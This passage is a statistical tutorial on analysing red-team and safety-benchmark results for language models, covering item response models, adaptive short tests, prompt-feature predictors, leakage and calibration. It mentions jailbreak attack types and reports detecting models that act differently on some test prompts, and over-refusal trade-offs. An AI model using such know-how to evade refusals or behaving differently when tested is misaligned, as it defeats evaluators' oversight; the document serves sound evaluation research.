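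Narrower intervals are surprising because allowing for dependence should normally widen them. The invented test shows how they can become narrower. For simplicity, the number of clusters is fixed, first at ten and then at nine, with prompts 9 and 10 in the same cluster.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, ten independent prompts | 15.0% | 8.7 points |
| Plain average, clustered error, nine families | 15.0% | 10.8 points |
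| Cluster model, ten clusters | 18.2% | 2.0 points |
| Cluster model, nine clusters | 13.4% | 1.9 points |

The estimate falls from 18.2% to 13.4% because the two most dangerous prompts now count as one cluster out of nine instead of two out of ten. This changes the quantity being estimated as well as correcting the estimate. Weighting clusters equally makes sense if the test contains too many prompts on one topic by accident, the problem that concerns Llewellyn and colleagues, but the result then depends on how the algorithm groups the prompts. The uniform prior also raises both estimates by adding one success and one failure to each cluster. Without it, they would be 15% and 9.7%.

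The standard errors are small because the model treats the clusters in the test as the whole population. It ignores the chance that another test would contain other families of prompts, so its interval cannot support conclusions about new kinds of prompt. Clustering also pools attempts, so the model treats prompts 9 and 10 as 40 attempts at a single rate, although their harmful shares were 40% and 85%. The weights offer some protection, since these counts favour separate clusters by about 26 to 1. A random effect for each prompt within its cluster would be a better safeguard, because it would allow related prompts to have different rates.

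### A Gaussian process over embeddings

Clusters draw sharp boundaries, so two prompts either share everything or nothing. A Gaussian process replaces them with a gradual decline in similarity. It is a distribution over smooth functions, here a function g that assigns a value to every point in the embedding space:

logit(θ) = β₀ + g(e) + u

covariance of g(e) and g(e′) = τ² exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

Here e and e′ are the embeddings of two prompts, d is the distance between them and u is a prompt's own deviation. The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the correlation between the two values of g falls with distance. The correlation is 0.61 when d = ℓ, 0.14 when d = 2ℓ and 0.01 when d = 3ℓ. If ℓ is very small, the prompts are all independent, and if it is very large, they all form one family.

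The model can estimate the harm rate of an untested prompt and gives a wider interval when that prompt is far from all the tested ones. The standard method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of prompts, but a few dozen prompts provide little information about ℓ.

Both approaches assume that prompts with similar embeddings have similar harm rates, which is only partly true. Ganguli and colleagues mapped their attacks by embedding and found clusters by theme, such as requests for personal information. Requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language, so harm rates do appear to differ between broad regions of the map. The evidence is less favourable for prompts that are close together. In the extreme pair that Angell and colleagues found, rephrasing a question raised its harm rate from almost nothing to 45%. A general-purpose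 embedding probably reflects a prompt's subject better than the details of wording that get past a refusal.

Analysts can check whether similar prompts have similar harm rates in their own data by shuffling the embeddings among the prompts and refitting the model. If the real embeddings don't predict held-out counts better than the shuffled ones, closeness in the embedding space isn't useful for predicting harm. Finding clusters in the texts isn't enough, because prompts that are close together can still have unrelated harm rates.

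### Dependence between kinds of harm

Dependence also arises within a single response when judges score it for several kinds of harm. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) sent 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven models. Three language-model judges scored each response from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. For each model, the table gives the average rank correlation over the six pairs of harms, first for all prompts and then for the 5% with the highest combined score.

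| Model | All prompts | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Mistral Large | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Average of all eleven models | 0.82 | 0.24 |

By the same design effect formula, four scores for one response with a correlation of 0.82 carry about as much information as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.82), or 1.2, independent scores. Finding a model worse on all four kinds of harm is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than finding it worse on one.

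SHARP combines the four scores h into a single score, 1 minus the product of the (1 − h) terms. This is the probability of at least one harm if the scores are probabilities and the harms are independent. Abhishek and colleagues claim neither and treat the result as a risk score. They argue, however, that the weaker correlations among the worst prompts support the formula where it matters most, because severe failures often involve one kind of harm more than the others.

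Selecting the worst prompts could produce much of this drop. A prompt can enter the worst 5% through a very high score on one harm or fairly high scores on several, so prompts in that group with a high score on one harm need not score as high on the others. If four normally distributed scores had a constant correlation of 0.82, their correlation among the 5% of prompts with the highest totals would be only about 0.29, close to the observed average of 0.24. Selection doesn't explain the differences between models, because in the same calculation Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have the lowest correlation among its worst prompts, but it had the highest. The real scores are far from normal, and each figure for the worst 5% is based on about 45 prompts.

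A better test would draw two responses to each prompt, select the worst prompts using the scores of the first responses, and measure the correlations in the scores of the second.

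## Item response models for prompts and models

The gap between models A and B in the invented test varied from prompt to prompt, but two models are too few to explain why. With results from dozens of models on the same prompts, an analyst can ask whether each prompt has one harm propensity that shifts with the model's safety, or a different one for every model. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, makes this question precise. Here the language model is the pupil, the prompt is the exam question, and a harmless response is a correct answer.

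### One parameter or two for each prompt

The one-parameter model is

logit(θ) = d − s

where s is the model's safety level and d is the prompt's difficulty, meaning how hard it is for models to stay safe on it. (Most papers call s the ability and write it as θ.) The harm rate is 50% when s equals d. Each extra unit of safety divides the odds of a harmful response by e, about 2.7, on every prompt, so the same prompts are the most dangerous for every model.

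As Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, this item response model is a mixed logistic model. It has one random intercept for each prompt and one for each model. In the earlier notation, d is β₀ + u and s is −m.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination λ for each prompt:

logit(θ) = λ(d − s)

A prompt with a large λ has a harm rate that falls steeply as models get safer, while a prompt with λ near zero has almost the same harm rate for all models. The ranking of prompts by harm rate can therefore differ between models. In mixed-model terms, each prompt now has its own slope on the safety level, but ordinary mixed-model software cannot fit the product of the two because the safety level is also unobserved. With 100 prompts and 50 models there are 5,000 harm rates, which the two-parameter model describes with 250 numbers,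 two for each prompt and one for each model. Any remaining variation is specific to a particular pair of prompt and model.

### Two prompts with the same average

Suppose five models have safety levels from −2 to 2. Prompt P has λ = 3 and d = −1, and prompt Q has λ = 0.2 and d = −4.3.

| Safety level of the model | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate of prompt P | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 30% |
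| Harm rate of prompt Q | 39% | 34% | 30% | 26% | 22% | 30% |

Both prompts have an average harm rate of 30% across the five models, so they contribute equally to the average ASR. Their difficulties differ only because d is the safety level at which the harm rate is 50%, and Q's nearly flat curve reaches 50% far outside the range of these models' safety levels.

One attempt provides this much information about a model's safety level:

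information = λ²θ(1 − θ)

The standard error after n attempts is 1/√(n × information per attempt). For a model at −1, an attempt on P gives information of 2.25 and an attempt on Q gives 0.009. Twenty attempts on P would give a standard error of 0.15, while twenty on Q would give 2.4, more than half the distance between the safest and the least safe model.

For a model at 2, the order reverses. P almost never draws a harmful response from it, and an attempt with Q is about six times as informative, although neither prompt provides much information. An evaluator who wants to rank these five models would keep P and discard Q, which would remove a prompt that draws a harmful response from the safest model 22% of the time.

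### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the two-parameter model to eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts and 192 language models. They collected one response to each prompt from each model at temperature 0 and scored it with the judge each benchmark prescribes. Removing unanswered prompts and those with the same result for every model left 5,067 prompts.

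They estimated a safety level for each model on each benchmark separately. For the 134 models with complete scores, they then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that could produce the correlations among the eight estimates. They chose three abilities, which explained 77% of the variance, compared with 69% for two and 47% for one.

| Benchmark | What it rewards | Judge | Ability |
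|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | fine-tuned language model | refusal strictness |
| AHB | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests that look harmful | language model | refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | truthful answers | text-similarity score | truthfulness |
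| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier | truthfulness |
| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | phrase matching | contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | safe handling of health requests | phrase matching | contextual harm |

The first ability is the easiest to interpret. Models that did well on HarmBench also did well on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89) and badly on OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), so a model can raise its harm-refusal scores by refusing more of everything. If all eight benchmarks are averaged into one "safety" score, losses on OR-Bench-Hard partly offset those gains.

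The other two abilities are harder to interpret. Do-Not-Answer is grouped with truthfulness even though it consists of harmful requests, and AdvBench is grouped with contextual harm even though its blunt requests depend little on context. The three groups also exactly match the type of judge. All four refusal-strictness benchmarks use language models as judges, both contextual-harm benchmarks use phrase matching, and the remaining two use other automatic scorers. Shared judging errors could therefore have produced some of the grouping. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not discuss this, but they describe their labels as summaries rather than validated constructs. Their checks firmly support at least two abilities and give mixed results on the third.

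They then tested shorter versions of the benchmarks on models left out of the fit. A fixed test of 25 prompts for each ability estimated the full score with a typical error of 4.7 points for refusal strictness, 4.1 for truthfulness and 6.5 for contextual harm. Random sets of 25 had errors of 6.2, 4.8 and 6.7, so choosing the prompts carefully made almost no difference for contextual harm.

An adaptive test instead chooses prompts for each model individually. After every response, it updates its estimate of s and sends the prompt that gives the most information at that level. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptive prompts gave errors 18% to 34% lower than ten random ones and ranked models almost as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. The adaptive method of Kher and colleagues differs in that it chooses repeated attempts on a fixed set of prompts for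 one model.

The advertised saving of 97% to 99% comes from using ten prompts instead of the whole benchmark, and ten random prompts give the same reduction. Small samples work partly because benchmark averages are easy to estimate. On a composite of all eight benchmarks, 25 adaptive prompts were as accurate as about 55 random ones, so the method itself roughly halves the number of prompts needed. With 50 prompts, random choice matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight individual benchmarks. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging improved the composite more than any method of choosing prompts. With 25 random prompts, it raised the rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.82.

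The fitted item response model also gives the probability of a model's whole pattern of responses, so an improbable pattern can reveal a model that behaves differently when tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used system prompts to tell models to be extra cautious, either on every prompt or only on some. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, this method detected at least 90% of the cases where models were cautious on only some prompts, but only 35% of those where they were cautious on all of them, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary safer model.

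### Six benchmarks and up to 82 models

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six benchmarks. They set aside ten models at a time, estimated the prompt parameters from the others, and measured how closely a short test reproduced the ranking of the ten. Their target was a rank correlation of 0.90, which allows, for example, two pairs of models to swap places if the models in each pair are two ranks apart.

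| Benchmark | Prompts | Models | Adaptive prompts needed for 0.90 | Correlation with that many random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | 6 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 51 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 77 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 29 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |

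The method failed on SafetyBench, where about 556 random prompts reached 0.90. On most benchmarks, using the same subset of prompts for every model required only slightly more prompts than the adaptive test.

Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that safety levels separate models whose ordinary scores are all close to the maximum. On the Anthropic set, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their safety levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the scale, since taking the logit of the ordinary score also stretches the top of the range. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% have logits of 3.1 and 6.9, but the underlying difference is still 43 failures versus one.

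Both studies found that a few dozen prompts are enough to rank a varied group of models, that prompts differ greatly in discrimination, and that the advantage over random choice shrinks as the test gets longer. Only Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found an advantage on HarmBench. They used 296 of its prompts and a larger group of models, and they measured the error of the score as well as the ranking. The studies are not fully independent, since the same mentoring programme supported both.

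### Are responses independent, given the safety level?

Item response models assume that a model's results on different prompts are independent given its safety level s. Families of similar prompts violate this assumption, which makes the standard error of s too small. Near-duplicate prompts also tend to receive inflated discrimination estimates because their results agree with each other, so a method that favours high discrimination may pick several of them.

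Zhang and colleagues checked this assumption for 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, which they sent to 61 configurations of 16 models. They subtracted the fitted probabilities from the results and correlated the residuals for each pair of prompts to get Yen's Q3. The average was 0.027 for prompts in the same harm category and 0.004 for other pairs, both far below the usual warning level of 0.2. But an average over a whole category can hide a few strongly dependent pairs.

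The test-takers are also related, because Zhang and colleagues ran most models at four sampling settings, and versions of the same model had nearly identical safety levels. Refitting with one configuration per model preserved the main results but left only 16 test-takers.

### One safety level or several?

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, studied this question on HarmBench alone, using results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. They held out a fifth of the results, predicted them from the rest, and scored the predictions by log-loss, where lower is better.

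| Item response model | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One safety level, two parameters per prompt | 0.470 |
| One safety level, one parameter per prompt | 0.330 |
| Separate levels for direct, contextual and copyright requests, two parameters per prompt | 0.258 |

Copyright requests caused much of the problem, probably because reproducing a song lyric depends on what a model has memorised. After the researchers removed these requests, using separate levels for direct and contextual requests still gave slightly better predictions than using one level (0.278 against 0.293).

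The first two rows raise a second concern, because the two-parameter model predicted worse than the one-parameter model, which is a special case of it. Its extra parameters captured noise, or the software found a poor fit. Spagliardi and colleagues used the same software to fit the two-parameter model to HarmBench results from the same leaderboard. Their rankings held up on new models, but their estimates of individual prompts' discrimination deserve less trust. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that two standard statistical criteria also disagreed. BIC favored the one-parameter model on seven of their eight benchmarks, while AIC favored the two-parameter model on all eight.

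Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall safety level. The two groups had clearly different results on 13 of 398 prompts, but only one such prompt remained when the models were matched separately on each type of request. The groups had 21 and 11 models, too few to rule out real differences between the companies.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for their own prompts, where a single dimension dominated the results. Its eigenvalue (a measure of how much variation a dimension captures) was 7.4 times that of the next, although the ratio was only 3.3 on a second benchmark. The findings are compatible if a set of similar direct requests measures roughly one thing and a mixed benchmark measures several.

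### What one response per prompt cannot show

One attempt per prompt on each model is not enough to determine how harm rates vary between prompts, or whether a harm propensity belongs to the prompt or to the pair of prompt and model. If a prompt elicits harmful responses from 30% of the models, and those models are no more or less safe overall than the rest, its discrimination is near zero whether its harm rate is 30% on every model or 100% on some and 0% on the others.

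Chance variation remains even at temperature 0. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated their calls, a model's results typically differed between runs on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer prompts and 25% of TruthfulQA prompts, where the judge applies a cut-off to a similarity score.

Zhang and colleagues sampled ten responses for each pair of prompt and model. In their simulations with one true dimension, the leading component accounted for 24% of the variation with one response per pair and 73% with ten. Their real data suggest that pairs have their own propensities for harm. The fitted probabilities typically differed from the observed shares of harmful responses by 13.6 points. Roughly 9% of responses were harmful, so if each share comes from ten responses, chance explains at most about 9 points of this difference. The remaining misfit would be about 10 points, because the two errors add as squares.

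### Old parameters and new models

Short tests save money only if the prompt parameters also hold for models built after the parameters were estimated. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which introduced the adaptive method that Spagliardi and colleagues extended, treats the parameters as fixed when it scores a new model, so errors in them do not enter the new model's standard error. These errors can be large. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and found that the 25 most discriminating AdvBench prompts in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Priors raised this to 68%.

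The two-parameter model can also lead to a poor choice of prompts. On the knowledge test MMLU, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that subsets chosen with the two-parameter model overstated scores by about 8 points, while subsets chosen with the one-parameter model worked as well for new models as for those used to fit it.

Both safety studies held out models at random, so the held-out models came from the same period as the rest. A harder test would estimate the parameters from older models and score later ones. *RIDE* (2025) found that the difficulty ranks of maths problems barely changed when five models were added to the original 35, but the 35 still made up most of the models in the second fit. Zhang and colleagues left out whole model families, which is closer to evaluating a new model. In that test, the prompt's average harm rate in the same language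 predicted harm better than the item response model. It gave a random harmful response a higher predicted risk than a random harmless one 86% of the time, against 83% for the item response model.

The problem is worse for safer models. Prompt P above provides about 1/2,000 as much information about a model at 2 as about one at −1. Stewart and colleagues found that nearly every model already passed nearly every prompt in three of the four harm datasets in HELM Safety. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore warn that the parameters describe prompts only relative to the models tested.

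### What a short test loses

Models with the same safety level can fail on different prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-prompt test could not tell apart on any benchmark. The median pair still gave different results on 1,052 of about 5,000 prompts. If the judges for the other benchmarks were as stable as the one for Do-Not-Answer, run-to-run variation would account for only about 320 of those differences.

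A short test is especially bad at detecting rare failures. Suppose a model always gives a harmful response to 5 of 1,000 prompts and never to the rest. These five add half a percentage point to its average harm rate, about a tenth of the typical error of the 25-prompt tests. A random set of 25 prompts would include at least one of the five only 12% of the time. An adaptive test might do worse, because prompts that almost every other model refuses provide little information, so the test rarely chooses them.

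Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed some of these prompts during calibration because every tested model refused them, which left no variation. So a later model's failure on one of those prompts would go unnoticed. Evaluators can use a short test to follow a model's average between full evaluations, but they still need the full set of prompts and repeated attempts to estimate the other target quantities.

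## Building and testing a predictor from prompt features

An item response model has a difficulty only for prompts that models have already answered. To estimate the harm rate of a new prompt, an analyst has to calculate its difficulty from the text. The linear logistic test model does this with a weighted sum:

d = γ₀ + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each x is a prompt feature, and the analyst estimates the weights γ from prompts with known results. More flexible predictors replace the sum with decision trees or a neural network. A good predictor would let evaluators pick out the riskiest prompts in a large collection before sampling any responses.

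### Three prediction tasks

Red-team results form a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each model. The difficulty of predicting an empty cell depends on which other cells are filled.

| Task | Results the analyst has | What the test must hold out |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt, known model | the model's results on other prompts | whole prompt families |
| Known prompt, new model | the prompt's results on other models | whole model families |
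| New prompt, new model | only other prompts on other models | both at once |

Splitting the cells at random doesn't test a predictor on any of these tasks. For example, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) has a grid of 2,622 prompts and 82 models. Holding out a random fifth of the cells would still leave results from about 65 other models in the training data for each held-out prompt. A predictor could score well by memorising which prompts usually succeed, but it would be useless for a new prompt.

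Biologists have had the same problem with pairs of molecules. The *Comparison Study of Computational Prediction Tools for Drug-Target Binding Affinities* reports that many studies still split drug-target pairs at random, which makes the results too optimistic, and that few test pairs in which both the drug and the target are new. *SPRINT* describes an analysis of protein pairs by Park and Marcotte. In nearly all earlier test sets, both proteins of a pair also appeared in the training data, but this was true of only 19% of the human pairs in a large database.

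A prompt's text cannot explain why two models respond to it differently. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gives the example of a request for a way into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, which one model refuses and another starts to answer, although the request's features are the same for both. A predictor therefore needs at least a separate intercept for each model, and separate feature weights if the models fail on different kinds of prompt. An analyst can estimate a new model's intercept from a small set of standard prompts.

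### Prompt features and their traps

| Feature | Source | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | author's label or a classifier | a topic missing from the training data has no weight |
| Harm category | labels supplied with the dataset | category systems differ, so the label can reveal the dataset |
| Length | a count of words or tokens | long prompts are often jailbreak templates, so length may stand in for the attack type |
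| Wording, such as role play | fixed rules or a language model's ratings | a rating guide written after reading the successful prompts will fit those prompts too well |
| Guard-model score | a classifier trained to flag unsafe text | the classifier may have trained on the test prompts |
| Embedding | a language model | its hundreds of numbers can identify a template or dataset |

The effect of prompt length differs between models, according to a plot in *Guardians of the Agentic System* (2025). Ratings of wording are easier to interpret than embeddings. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) uses language models to rate four linguistic features of each message, then gives only those ratings to simple classifiers.

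A guard model's score is a prompt feature only if it is based on the prompt alone, and many of the 18 guard models in *TRACE* (2026) can judge both prompts and responses. Familiarity with public test prompts can also inflate a guard model's measured performance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten guard models and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on newly written prompts, which may mean that public benchmarks had leaked into the training data. Even an accurate prompt score measures how harmful the request is, not whether the model being tested will comply. A blunt request for bomb instructions should score very high, although most models refuse it, while a disguised version may score low and succeed.

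Labels such as topic and attack strategy usually leave much of the variation between prompts unexplained. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fits a mixed model of attack success with effects for the strategy, the scenario and the way the attack was carried out. The remaining standard deviation between prompts was 1.92 on the logit scale, so two prompts with the same labels that lie one standard deviation apart differ almost sevenfold in their odds of success.

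### Features computed from responses

Leakage occurs when a predictor uses information that would not be available when the prediction is made. In a red-team test, the length of the response, the judge's confidence and a harm category assigned after reading the answers all leak the outcome. Using them is like predicting high blood pressure from a patient's prescriptions for it. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for research that uses machine learning, cites a prominent hypertension study that used such features, and warns that they are easier to miss when there are many features.

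Averages can also leak test results into the predictor. If prompts 9 and 10 of the invented test formed one topic, their topic mean of 62.5% would include the two results that the analyst wants to predict. The analyst should therefore calculate topic means from the training prompts only. Copying rare harmful cases to balance the data also causes leakage if it happens before the split, because copies of the same prompt can end up in both the training and test sets.

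Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected surveys from 17 fields that had found leakage in 329 papers. They also re-examined civil war predictions, where several papers claimed that complex models greatly outperformed logistic regression. Once they removed the leakage, all of these claims failed, and none of the errors could be detected by reading the papers.

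### Components varied on purpose

Features of existing prompts are correlated. Role-play prompts are longer and more likely to come from a template, so a model's weight for length partly reflects the effect of role play. An analyst can separate these effects by building prompts from parts and trying every combination.

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, divide a prompt into slots, called strata. Each slot holds one of several texts or stays empty. Every text becomes a 0-or-1 variable, and a regression estimates how much including that text changes the outcome. The regression is linear for a graded outcome and logistic for a yes-or-no one.

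Their demonstration concerns arithmetic rather than harm. Each prompt placed one of seven instructions, or none, and a subset of ten worked sums before the question "3+2=". Half of the ten sums were wrong. Every combination was included, which gave 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts for each of two models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. The outcome was the probability of the token "5" after the full prompt, divided by its probability after the question alone.

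The separate effects of the texts explained 72% of the variance for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B. Lauziere and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the models, so the outcomes contained no sampling noise, and the rest of the variance must come from texts that change each other's effects. The bare question scores 1 by definition, but the regression predicts 3.3 for it with GPT-OSS-20B. The effects also differed between models. "Pretend you're a math expert" lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by 3.1 and raised Mistral-7B's by 0.05.

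A harm version would place the components around many different requests and give each request its own random slopes. Machado and colleagues switched three such components on and off (a cautious system prompt, an opening instruction and a jailbreak), which gives eight versions of each request. Ten components would give 1,024. The design measures the effects of the chosen components well, but it cannot predict the harm rate of a prompt that contains none of them.

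### Loss, regularisation and calibration

The usual loss for a predicted rate p and an observed share s is the log loss, which is the fractional logit expression with its sign reversed:

−[s ln(p) + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)]

Squared error penalizes mistakes on small rates too lightly. If the true rate is 1%, predictions of 0.1% and 1.9% have the same squared error, but the first adds about five times as much to the expected log loss. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) used log loss to train a predictor of whether a particular language model would misread a message. It tested each message-model pair six times and used the share of failures as s, without counting the six repeats as independent examples. If the number of attempts varies greatly between prompts, the beta-binomial likelihood is a better choice because it weights the prompts accordingly.

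An embedding may have more dimensions than the test has prompts, and an unrestricted regression would then fit the training data perfectly. Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. The L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of squared weights and shrinks them all. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of their absolute values and sets many to exactly zero. Lauziere and colleagues chose the strength of their L1 penalty using the same prompts they used for fitting. For prediction, the analyst should choose the penalty strength on held-out prompt families, because a random split favours models that memorise templates and so leads to too weak a penalty.

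A predictor is calibrated if prompts with a predicted rate of 2% turn out harmful 2% of the time. Training often spoils calibration at low rates because analysts give the rare harmful cases extra weight. If harmful verdicts count w times, the predicted odds come out w times too high, and the analyst has to subtract ln(w) from each logit. Yang and colleagues used extra failure cases for training but kept the natural failure rate in the data for calibration and testing. A common repair is to fit two numbers, a and b, on held-out prompts:

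logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

Calibration at low rates is hard to check. If 100 prompts each have a true harm rate of 1% and are tried once, there is a 37% chance of seeing no harmful response. Bins of equal width, such as 0% to 10%, would put almost every prompt in the first bin, so it is better to give each bin the same number of prompts. The expected calibration error, which averages the gap between predicted and observed rates over the bins, should be judged against the harm rate. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) found an error of 0.03 for one predictor of correct answers, on models that answered between 10% and 84% of the questions correctly. With a harm rate of 3%, an error of that size would be as large as the rate itself.

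### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect predictor cannot match the observed shares exactly, because they contain chance. Write the share as s = θ + e, where e averages zero for every prompt and has variance θ(1 − θ)/n. The prediction p comes from the text alone, so it is unrelated to e, and the squared error splits into two parts:

average of (s − p)² = average of (θ − p)² + average of θ(1 − θ)/n

A perfect predictor has p = θ, which removes only the first part. The share of variance explained, R², is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of s. The variance of s has the two parts given earlier for any observed share, so

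highest possible R² = variance of θ / (variance of θ + average of θ(1 − θ)/n)

In the invented test, the variance of θ is 0.073 and the average of θ(1 − θ) is 0.062.

| Attempts per prompt | Perfect predictor | Predictor that explains half the variance of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 27% |
| 5 | 85% | 43% |
| 20 | 96% | 48% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

An R² of 27% would be poor for predicting each prompt's share of harmful responses over 100 attempts, but it would be half the achievable maximum for predicting a single verdict per prompt. Analysts should therefore report the maximum achievable R² beside the observed one.

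The ceiling on a predictor's performance for single verdicts is the intraclass correlation ρ. Ten prompts give only a rough estimate of ρ, which differs widely between attacks, models and judges.

Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, use the same formula for predictions of brain activity, but take its square root because they measure correlation. In the invented test, the highest possible correlation with single verdicts is √0.54, or 0.74. They cite earlier work showing that researchers often confuse this limit with the limit on explained variance, which is 0.54 here. Someone who made that mistake would call a correlation of 0.54 perfect, although it explains only 29% of the variance.

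### Holding out families and attack types

To test a predictor on new prompts, the analyst splits the data by prompt family, keeping all prompts from one template or seed request on the same side of the split. The analyst chooses the penalty and recalibrates using only the training families. A second test holds out a whole attack type, such as role play or translation into a rare language, to show how the predictor would handle an untried type of attack.

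Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how the train-test split affects classifiers that detect malicious prompts, a task related to predicting harmful responses. He combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts and trained a logistic regression on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one, was 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 when he held out whole datasets. With three other models, the gap was between 8 and 16.5 points.

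Several of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so recognising the dataset was enough to get the label right. A classifier trained to identify the dataset from the model's internal features was right 96.6% of the time. None of the seven standard remedies tested closed the gap. The official test sets didn't reveal the problem because they came from the same sources as the training data. *General Scales* found an even larger drop for an embedding-based predictor of correct answers, whose AUROC fell from 0.81 with random splits to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, on new benchmarks.

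A prompt can share its request with some prompts and its template with others. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a released set of attacks that all make the same request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. The researchers rebuilt the set with 850 different requests, but the new prompts still share one template, so an analyst would have to hold out requests and templates separately. Attack-type labels can also be wrong. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) uses a classifier to assign many of them, and a mislabelled prompt could stay in the training data when its close relatives are held out.

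A predictor may score well on held-out attack types only because they resemble the types it was trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn, and its detector still caught 99.98% of the attacks on average. All four families aim to make a model reveal its system prompt, so this result is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch attacks with other goals.

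### Baselines and scoring rules

A predictor should beat simple baselines on the same held-out prompts. One baseline is the mean harm rate across all training prompts, which uses no features. Another is the mean rate for each topic, which shows whether the predictor adds anything to the topic label. For a known prompt and a new model, the prompt's rate on an older model is a strong baseline.

If the new model is safer, the older model's rates need rescaling. In the invented test, using model A's shares to predict model B's gives an average squared error of 0.035, twice the 0.017 from predicting B's mean of 8% for every prompt. Predicting 2% plus 0.4 times A's share lowers the error to 0.006, but the 2% and the 0.4 come from the same ten prompts, so a fair test would estimate them from other prompts. A's unadjusted shares have infinite log loss because A gave no harmful responses to prompt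 5 and B gave two. The shrunken estimates from a beta-binomial fit avoid this.

Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, is a poor measure for rare harm. Suppose 10,000 prompts get one attempt each and 300 responses (3%) are harmful. 500 of the prompts have a harm rate of 40%, and the other 9,500 have a rate of about 1%. If a predicted rate above 50% counts as "harmful", a predictor that gives every prompt its true rate has 97% accuracy, the same as one that predicts 0% for every prompt. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted rate and the 0-or-1 verdict. Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log loss.

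| Prediction | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | AUROC | Average predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every prompt | 97% | infinite | 0.030 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 3% for every prompt | 97% | 0.135 | 0.029 | 0.50 | 3% |
| The true rates | 97% | 0.089 | 0.022 | 0.82 | 3% |
| The true rates, distorted by a weight of 32 on harmful cases | 96% | 0.386 | 0.095 | 0.82 | 29% |

Accuracy is the same for a perfect predictor and for one that calls every prompt safe. AUROC separates these two, but it does not detect that the predictor in the last row forecasts almost ten times too much harm, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that AUROC does not depend on the numbers of positive and negative cases either. AUROC is enough for choosing which prompts to test first, but forecasting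 the number of harmful responses requires the log loss, the Brier score and a calibration check.

The perfect predictor's AUROC is only 0.82, because a third of the harmful responses come from the 9,500 low-rate prompts. Its Brier score is 25% lower than that of a constant 3% prediction, and this reduction is the noise ceiling for single verdicts in this example.

The difference in log loss between a predictor and a baseline also needs an interval. The analyst can calculate this difference for each prompt and then resample whole families, as with any average over related prompts.

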